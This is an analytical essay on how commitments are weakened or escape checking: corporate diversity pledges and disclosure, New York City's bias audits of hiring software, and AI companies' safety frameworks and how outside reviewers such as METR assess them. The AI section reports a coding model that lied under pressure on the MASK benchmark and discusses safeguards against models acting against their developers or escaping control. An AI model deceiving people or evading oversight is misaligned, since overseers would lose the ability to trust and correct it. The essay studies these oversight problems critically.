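In June 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. The ruling concerned only universities, but companies applied it to their own hiring, according to Columbia Business School's *SCOTUS admissions policy becomes hiring policy*. In January 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14173 revoked federal contractors' hiring goals and directed agencies to target diversity programmes at private companies. HR Dive reports that Target, BlackRock and others then dropped their diversity goals.

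A company can withdraw from a diversity pledge by dropping its target, by no longer publishing its figures, or by changing the makeup of its workforce. News reports often don't distinguish between these. The table covers the first two for companies in the S&P 500. The figures on pay come from Kerber (2025), *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics*, and those on board candidates and EEO-1 reports come from Morrison (2026), *Board & Workplace Diversity*. The share of companies that state their number of women directors comes from Axios, *How many women on the board?* (2025). The figures on annual reports come from Morrison (2026), *DEI Disclosure Trends Continue to Evolve*, and Center On Executive Compensation, *2025 Disclosures* (2025).

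| Companies in the S&P 500 that | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tied executives' pay to diversity | 57% | 52% | 22% | – |
| committed to considering women and minorities for board seats | – | 41% | 22% | 12% |
| published their EEO-1 data | – | 79% | 57% | – |
| stated how many directors were women | – | 91% | 60% | – |
| mentioned diversity in their annual report | – | 97% | 78% | 55% |
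| used "DEI" or a similar term in their annual report | – | 90% | 34% | 8% |

Companies cut their diversity language faster than the substance behind it. In early 2026 more than half of the companies still mentioned diversity in some form, and 75% of those used the word "inclusion". Disclosures about equal pay stayed at about their 2024 level. Only 5% of these companies published EEO-1 data in 2019, so the practice was recent. Some that stopped still have an old year's figures on their websites.

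The first two rows also depend on what companies publish, so they may reflect less disclosure rather than dropped targets. Farient Advisors, the consultancy behind the pay figures, counted companies whose proxy statements said they used diversity measures. A board that kept such a measure but stopped mentioning it would look the same as one that abolished it. Counts also differ between researchers. Herrera Lopez and Kim put the share of S&P 500 companies with diversity pay goals at 41% in 2024, not 52%.

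Written rules for choosing directors are easier to track because companies publish them in their governance documents. Green and Sirtori (2026) report in *Almost all top U.S. companies had board diversity rules* that 61 of the 100 largest companies have removed diversity criteria for directors since 2023, including Apple, Alphabet, Amazon and Wells Fargo. More than 30 have kept theirs.

### Directors and executives after the withdrawal

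Women made up 46% of new S&P 500 directors in 2023 and 29% in 2026. The drop is the clearest sign that the people chosen have changed along with the rules, but it could also reflect a demand for experience. Former chief executives, who are mostly white men, took 37% of the new seats in 2026, the highest share since 2012, and boards often say they want them when the economy is uncertain. It would help to know whether the drop began before most boards removed their diversity criteria.

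The two explanations may overlap. Adediran told The Wall Street Journal (*DEI Rules That Changed Corporate Boards Are Vanishing*) that when boards pay less attention to diversity, directors go back to calling their friends.

The share of all directors who are women will respond slowly, because boards replace only about one director a year:

yearly change in women's share of seats = fraction of seats refilled × (women's share of new directors − women's share of departing directors)

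On 11-seat boards that each replace one director a year, a fall in women's share of new directors from 46% to 29% reduces the yearly change in their share of all seats by 17 / 11, or about 1.5 percentage points. Women's share of all seats would still rise if they made up less than 29% of departing directors. A company could therefore truthfully report a record number of women directors while appointing fewer women than before.

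There is less evidence about executives. Washington Technology's *Nearly 7 out of 10 Top 100 firms have no Black execs* (2026) counts senior leaders at the 100 largest technology contractors to the federal government. Black executives held 5.6% of the jobs in 2020 and 4.3% in 2026. Their number rose from about 38 to 47, but the number of jobs counted grew from 680 to 1,093, which may explain some of the fall in their share. Women's share rose from 22.6% to about 29%, where it has stayed for three years. The share of all minority executives fell from 13.1% to 11.8% in the past year, which a few ordinary departures could explain. Washington Technology says it can't directly attribute these figures to policy.

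Published workforce figures may become misleading as more companies withhold them. Suppose ten companies publish the minority share of their managers, which is 30% at five and 20% at the other five, for an average of 25%. A year later the share has fallen by one point at every company, and three of the lower five have stopped publishing. The average of the remaining seven is 26%, so the published average has risen despite the decline at every company. This is a realistic risk because contractors with more minority managers were already more likely to publish their EEO-1 forms voluntarily.

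### Were the pledges expendable, or did companies go quiet?

If a pledge had been changing whom a company hired, hiring should change after the company drops the pledge. If hiring stays the same, the pledge may never have had an effect, or the company may have kept the practice and stopped talking about it. Staffing figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

The pledges can be read as expendable from the start. Few companies made strong commitments in 2020, and later talk about diversity had little to do with hiring. Companies dropped the language within about two years of coming under pressure, though it's not clear they had to. HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing* describes a study by Berkeley researchers, who tracked share prices and revenue after the January 2025 order and concluded that companies faced no market penalty for keeping their programmes.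 But the companies that kept them may have been the ones with the least to fear, and executives had to decide before anyone knew the result.

On the other reading, companies said less publicly about diversity but kept their practices. *DEI in Transition* (Jones and Marchis-Mouren, 2025) reports that many companies published less about their staff in 2025 while still tracking the figures internally. More boards also put a committee in charge of diversity. In the Russell 3000, an index that covers most listed American companies by value, 138 companies named such a committee for the first time and 28 stopped naming one. *Doing More, Saying Less* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that the share of companies linking executives' pay to diversity had also risen earlier, from 66% in 2022 to 69% in 2023, among 233 large companies.

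The new board committees are weak evidence that companies have continued their diversity work. Jones and Marchis-Mouren think boards set them up partly to manage legal risk, which a committee can do by closing programmes. The pay links fell sharply in 2025, so companies' silence may have been only a first step towards dropping them.

Both readings are probably right about some companies. The earlier evidence suggests that public language and general targets were expendable, since neither seems to have changed hiring much. Task forces had a better record in the workplaces that Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied, so losing them would matter more. In 2025, 10% of the 100 largest companies removed references to diversity councils or task forces from their annual reports. Removing the reference may have done no harm if the company kept its task force, but a company that dissolved its task force may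 promote fewer women for years.

### The proposal to end the federal count

The EEO-1 report could help settle this, because employers must file it whether or not they talk about diversity. Researchers with access to the forms could compare companies that dropped their pledges with those that kept them, as Miller did with contractors that lost their contracts. The EEOC's proposal would end the EEO-1, along with similar reports from apprenticeship programmes, unions, state and local governments, schools and colleges.

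The EEOC argues that collecting the data may itself violate the Constitution. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, when the government treats people differently by race, and the EEOC says the reports fail it, partly because they may push employers to discriminate. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Comment on EEO Data Collection Proposed Rule* (2026), which several groups submitted on 24 August, replies that counting people does not treat them differently. The groups note that Title VII itself requires employers to keep records and make reports, and that the EEOC cites no case applying strict scrutiny to data collection. They also object that the public had only 30 days to comment.

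The groups give examples of how investigators have used the forms. In 2011 the EEOC saw from EEO-1 data that Bass Pro Shops, an outdoor goods chain, employed few Black and Latino workers, and its investigation then found biased remarks by managers. In another case, the agency saw from the forms that a California supermarket chain's workforce was almost entirely Latino, and investigated why it had not hired others. The second case weakens the claim that the count mainly pushes employers to favour minorities.

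If the EEOC adopts the rule, researchers will have to measure the effects of the withdrawal mostly from figures that companies choose to publish and from estimates based on online profiles. State laws and lawsuits will still make some company data public. New York City's pension funds, for example, have sued a company that refused to let shareholders vote on publishing its EEO-1 report.

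## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Companies that made diversity pledges chose which figures to publish, and many stopped publishing when the politics changed. New York City instead required employers to publish one kind of figure. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants. Since July 2023, employers that use such software in hiring or promotion decisions have had to hire an outside auditor to test it for bias every year and post the results online. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

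### What the law requires

The city council passed the law in 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also enforces it. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) applies to software that makes predictions or classifies people, and in which a computer determines at least some of the factors that matter. The result can be a score, a tag, a ranking or a recommendation. The rule does not cover programs that only transcribe interviews.

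The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person. For example, an employer that rejects everyone a program scores below 60 needs an audit. Another employer could use the same program without an audit if it shows recruiters the score but tells them to give more weight to the CV.

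The employer may pay for the audit, but the auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary of the results in the careers section of its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

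Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024). If it means one tool, an employer can be fined at most $547,500 a year for each tool. Only employers can be fined, although most of them lease the software from vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction.

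### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool passes people from different groups:

selection rate = people in the group whom the tool passes / people in the group who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Auditors calculate the impact ratio by sex, by race and for each combination of the two, using the categories on the EEO-1 form. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women have an impact ratio of 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a court can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8 or find none when it is below.

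Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio for a tool. DCWP's rules include sample results for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", with ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could post a table like that and comply with the law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

A good ratio may mean little, because it depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. A hypothetical company has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and interviews 880 people. At first it sets a strict cut-off in its software and interviews everyone who passes. Then it lowers the cut-off and has recruiters choose the 880 from a longer list.

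| | Strict cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Men the tool passes | 500 (50%) | 950 (95%) |
| Women the tool passes | 380 (38%) | 800 (80%) |
| Impact ratio in the audit | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Men interviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Women interviewed | 380 | 380 |
| Impact ratio for interviews | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The audited ratio has climbed above 0.8, but the company interviews the same number of men and the same number of women as before. The gap between the pass rates has widened from 12 percentage points to 15. When almost everybody passes, the ratio gets close to 1 whatever the tool does.

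The recruiters' step looks acceptable too. They interview 52.6% of the men on the longer list and 47.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.90. But across both steps, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.84 × 0.90, or 0.76. The law does not require an audit of the second step, because people carry it out. If the recruiters had chosen differently, the lower cut-off might have helped women, and the audit results would have been the same.

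Audits of tools that score applicants have a related problem. The rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants, but few employers interview the top half. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is a reassuring 0.92. The same tool might put 65 men and 35 women in the top 100. If the company interviews only those 100, the ratio of interview rates is 0.54.

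### 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues found no audit or notice on the websites of nearly all the employers they checked, but they don't conclude that these employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use hiring software, or might have decided that the law does not cover its use. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have paid for an audit and kept it private, put it on a page that is hard to find, or sent its notices by email. Some of these explanations are lawful and some are not. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning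 that they can count employers that comply but can't tell from outside whether the rest are violating the law.

Of the 26 employers that replied when asked, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. That could be true of all 23, since the law defines the software it covers narrowly. But nobody checks an employer's decision that it is exempt, and the employer doesn't have to record it. In Norway, a company that wanted to escape the board quota had to change its legal form, so researchers could count the companies that left. A New York employer can leave the law's scope by deciding that an interview counts for more than the software's score. AI companies that define their own safety tests have a similar freedom.

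One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, evidently because of the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on the recruiters who replaced the software, for whom employers don't have to publish impact ratios.

Publishing an audit can also be riskier than staying silent. A rejected applicant could use a posted ratio below 0.8 as evidence in court, and a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fines. The published ratios look suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 that Wright and colleagues collected below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These are recollections from people in a new trade, so they can't establish how common the practice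 is. But they fit the pattern among federal contractors, which were more likely to publish their EEO-1 forms if they had more minority managers.

### What the published audits contain

For a later study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wants stricter rules, but the team has released its data and code for others to check.

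They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This conflicts less with the nine in 386 than it seems to, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and needs only one low ratio to count toward the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

Some low ratios will be due to chance. In another of DCWP's sample tables, a tool passes 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. If it had passed one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they still publish the group's size and selection rate. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. But because the cutoff is a percentage, an audit of 500,000 applicants could leave out a group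 of 9,000, which is plenty for a reliable estimate.

Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If *x* applicants are unknown, and all of them belong to one group, then that group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

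passed / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (passed + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

In DCWP's sample table, the tool passed 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.84. According to a note, another 250 people were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it passed them all.

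Neither extreme is likely, but under this method 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The missing data don't show that the tools are biased, but they leave many of the good ratios unproven.

The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, as the rules normally require. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In at least one audit, the test data was close to meaningless because the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which will treat every group alike whatever the real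 tool does.

Real records can mislead too, because an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Several employers using tools from one vendor, HireVue, had posted partly identical results, which pooling may well explain. Pooling is legal, but employers set their own cut-offs, so a pooled ratio may not describe what happened at any one of them.

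Some reports left out facts that the law requires. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find when the employer began using the tool. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, although an employer needs a new audit every year if it keeps using the tool. Some of the employers behind the other 12 may have stopped using their tools, but the public has no way to know.

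Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made strong claims. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

### The state's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

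DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the auditors made test complaints by calling the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it would benefit from tougher enforcement. Even a perfect helpline might not have produced many complaints, since applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

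DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. These were not proven violations, and some companies may have had more than one. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office on possible violations.

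The choice of companies is more revealing than the score. All 32 came from lists that Cornell University researchers and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so the city's check could not have included a company that had kept a bad audit private.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to handle complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because a department that relies on complaints and receives few will find little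 evidence of non-compliance.

### Enforcement in 2026 and laws elsewhere

The city has since gained more capacity to enforce its laws. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division. It lists decisions made by algorithms among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the commissioner's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

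More inspectors could catch missing dates and invented data. They would find it harder to show that an employer had wrongly declared itself exempt, because that depends on how much weight its recruiters gave a score. Wright and colleagues would avoid this problem by covering any system that gives applicants a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses it. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool. Either change would make it easier to tell why an employer had published no audit. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which looks less promising on its own, because the hypothetical company could meet it by lowering its cut-off.

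Other states have not copied the audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two of their laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, and has required them to tell employees when they use it. The ban addresses discrimination directly and gives employers no published ratio to improve, but somebody still has to discover the discrimination. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits. It also lets courts consider an employer's testing for bias when judging a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test seriously, whereas in New York the main legal effect of an honest audit may be to help people suing the employer.

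## Safety commitments made by AI companies

An employer in New York can decide for itself that its hiring software falls outside the bias-audit law. AI companies have even more freedom over safety. They write most of the rules they promise to follow, run most of the tests and usually judge the results. Since 2023 they have made promises to governments and published their own safety policies, and outsiders have started to score both.

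The harms that AI safety commitments are meant to prevent are hard to count. The worst ones, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control, have not happened, so no company can show that it has made them rarer. Companies instead report proxies, such as test results, safeguards and published documents.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which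 a thief could use to run a copy), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as detecting cancer early.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so on a literal reading, a company that stayed behind the leaders had promised nothing about its models. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

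At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish and follow safety frameworks, policies on which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own limits. Each company therefore agreed to state in advance what would make it stop, whereas the White House commitments were a list of actions to take.

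### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

A capability threshold is the level of ability in a model at which a framework requires new safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has one for AI that does AI research. The fear is that models good enough to help build their successors would improve faster than people could check them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, under the current wording, Anthropic crosses the threshold if one of its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its models start to improve at twice the baseline pace.

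If a laboratory's models gained 10 points a year on some index of ability before AI did much of the research, doubling that pace would mean 20 points a year. Anthropic must compare its present pace with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a laboratory that reaches 20 points only by hiring people and buying chips does not cross the threshold. The trend must also look likely to bring still faster progress. Anthropic must count doublings it expects as well as those it has observed.

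This is much more precise than most of what AI companies have promised, but it still lets Anthropic choose the index, the baseline and the forecast.

### Scoring companies by what they publish

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They judged 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to "advance privacy".

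Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

The companies did especially badly on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three possible points, and the average implies that Google and Amazon earned one each.

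A zero here means that the researchers found no published evidence, and the company may still protect its weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies "themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish", and that only one of the eight commitments obliged them to publish anything. Meta, for instance, scored 67% overall and zero on weight security. If it already had all three practices and published a description of them, it would gain three indicators and rise to 77%, level with Google, but its weights would be no safer. They might even be less safe, since a detailed account of security can help a thief.

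The scores can also overstate companies' performance. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either and still received full marks. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step towards meeting a commitment even if the company also did something that worked against it.

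The score measures disclosure, like the investor ratings that rose with how much companies wrote about diversity but had no visible relation to whom they employed. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and had little choice but to rely on disclosure, because nobody outside the companies could see their practices. They mainly criticize the White House for creating no way to check whether companies kept their promises. They suggest that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

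### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Outsiders can read AI companies' safety frameworks even when they can't see the companies' practices. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks published since the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

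Nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules, so low scores against that standard are unsurprising. The researchers therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best commitment any company has already made on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Copying the best promise on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
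| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in the last row, which requires no new science, only naming people and giving them authority. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In the American workplaces that Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied, making somebody responsible was followed by broader gains than training was, so this may be the easiest improvement available to AI companies. That assumes the finding carries over to them, which is a guess.

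The frameworks were also vague about when a company would act. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. None scored above 25% for stating how much risk the company would accept. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry relax its standards without any company breaking its commitments.

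Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments between one version of a framework and the next without clearly justifying the change. Outsiders can compare the versions to see that a requirement was removed, but unless the company publishes a list of changes with reasons, they can't tell whether it dropped the requirement because it was useless or because it was inconvenient.

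The researchers acknowledge that a framework's score shows little about a company's conduct, because they judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could raise its score by promising more, but it would then have more commitments it could fail to keep.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. Its if-then rules required the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. This was the strongest promise any leading AI company had made, but version 3.0 removed that core commitment in February 2026. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that this case matters more than any other because it reveals a kind of failure that current laws can't address.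 Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold would have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't bind itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

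Safety thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. A company is supposed to act when a measurement crosses a threshold, but the more burdensome the action, the more reason the company has to find that the measurement falls short. The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies based on such thresholds once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduce returns.

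Gallagher also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, less detailed document to comply with a California law that lets the state fine companies for breaking their own frameworks. The detailed policy stayed voluntary, and the binding one sets no firm safeguards for its risk levels. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with the binding document, because it requires so little.

Any weakening of Anthropic's policy has been public, because the company publishes recent versions alongside marked-up copies that show every change. This is close to what Stelling and colleagues had asked for. The policy went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Marked-up copies let outsiders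 see how a threshold has changed, but they don't stop the company from changing it.

### OpenAI and the "ambiguous" safeguard

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most advanced coding model and the first it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acted against its developers' wishes.

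According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard the framework required. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

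OpenAI's reading is plausible. A model that hacks well but loses track of its aims after an hour is less dangerous on its own than one that can carry out a plan for weeks, and the people who wrote a rule may know best what they meant by it. But the reading depends on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure.

| A model with High cyber capability whose long-range autonomy is | Safeguards required, on the critics' reading | Safeguards required, on OpenAI's reading |
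|---|---|---|
| shown | yes | yes |
| ruled out | yes | no |
| impossible to measure | yes | in effect, no |

GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the third row. As OpenAI reads its commitment, it must install the safeguard only after showing that a model has a dangerous ability, so it has fewer obligations when it can measure less. It could instead have required the safeguard unless it could rule the ability out. That default better serves the purpose of a safety rule, because the abilities a company can't measure are the most likely to surprise it.

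OpenAI probably failed to meet its framework as written. Its own admission on page 29 is better evidence of this than its critics' opinions. Outsiders cannot check whether it failed to do what it had intended to promise, because it explained that intention only when a model had reached the threshold. No independent body settles such disputes before a release.

Google had a dispute similar to xAI's about whether a rule applied. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations still applied, and later added that further evaluations by Google had shown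 the update to be safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. This is plausible, but Google had not confirmed it.

In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models say things they don't believe when under pressure. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In terms of the hypothetical firm with a 30% target for women managers, Google may have relabelled a model, while xAI excluded one from its rule.

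### Anthropic and the factor of two

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research was about a number very close to the threshold, not about whether the rule applied. Anthropic had calculated that number from figures that few outsiders could see.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Its models had by then reached the top of its standard tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about them, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It expected Anthropic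 to revise the public version after the review.

In its August report, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its progress, but "by less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after METR's staff had read the unpublished version. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by July.

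According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

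The public statement that the figure was below 2 was accurate, since the figure was 1.97, but it would also have been accurate at 1.1. Someone who read only the August report could not have known whether Anthropic was comfortably short of its threshold or might have reached it. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

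The estimate was too rough to show which side of the line Anthropic was on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the later period. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main statistical estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

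Staff also told METR, in informal polls on the company's messaging system, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if it was true, a researcher who sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for the computers, and all ten may fail. The policy distinguishes the productivity of researchers from the progress of models. A company could publish the 12 to suggest that AI was transforming its research, or the "less than 2" to look cautious.

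The choice of baseline makes the judgement harder still. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in October. Suppose progress was running at exactly twice its old pace. The old pace counts as 1, AI adds 0.8 and everything else, such as new staff, adds 0.2. Then

pace compared with the past = 2 / 1 = 2

pace compared with what it would have been without AI = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

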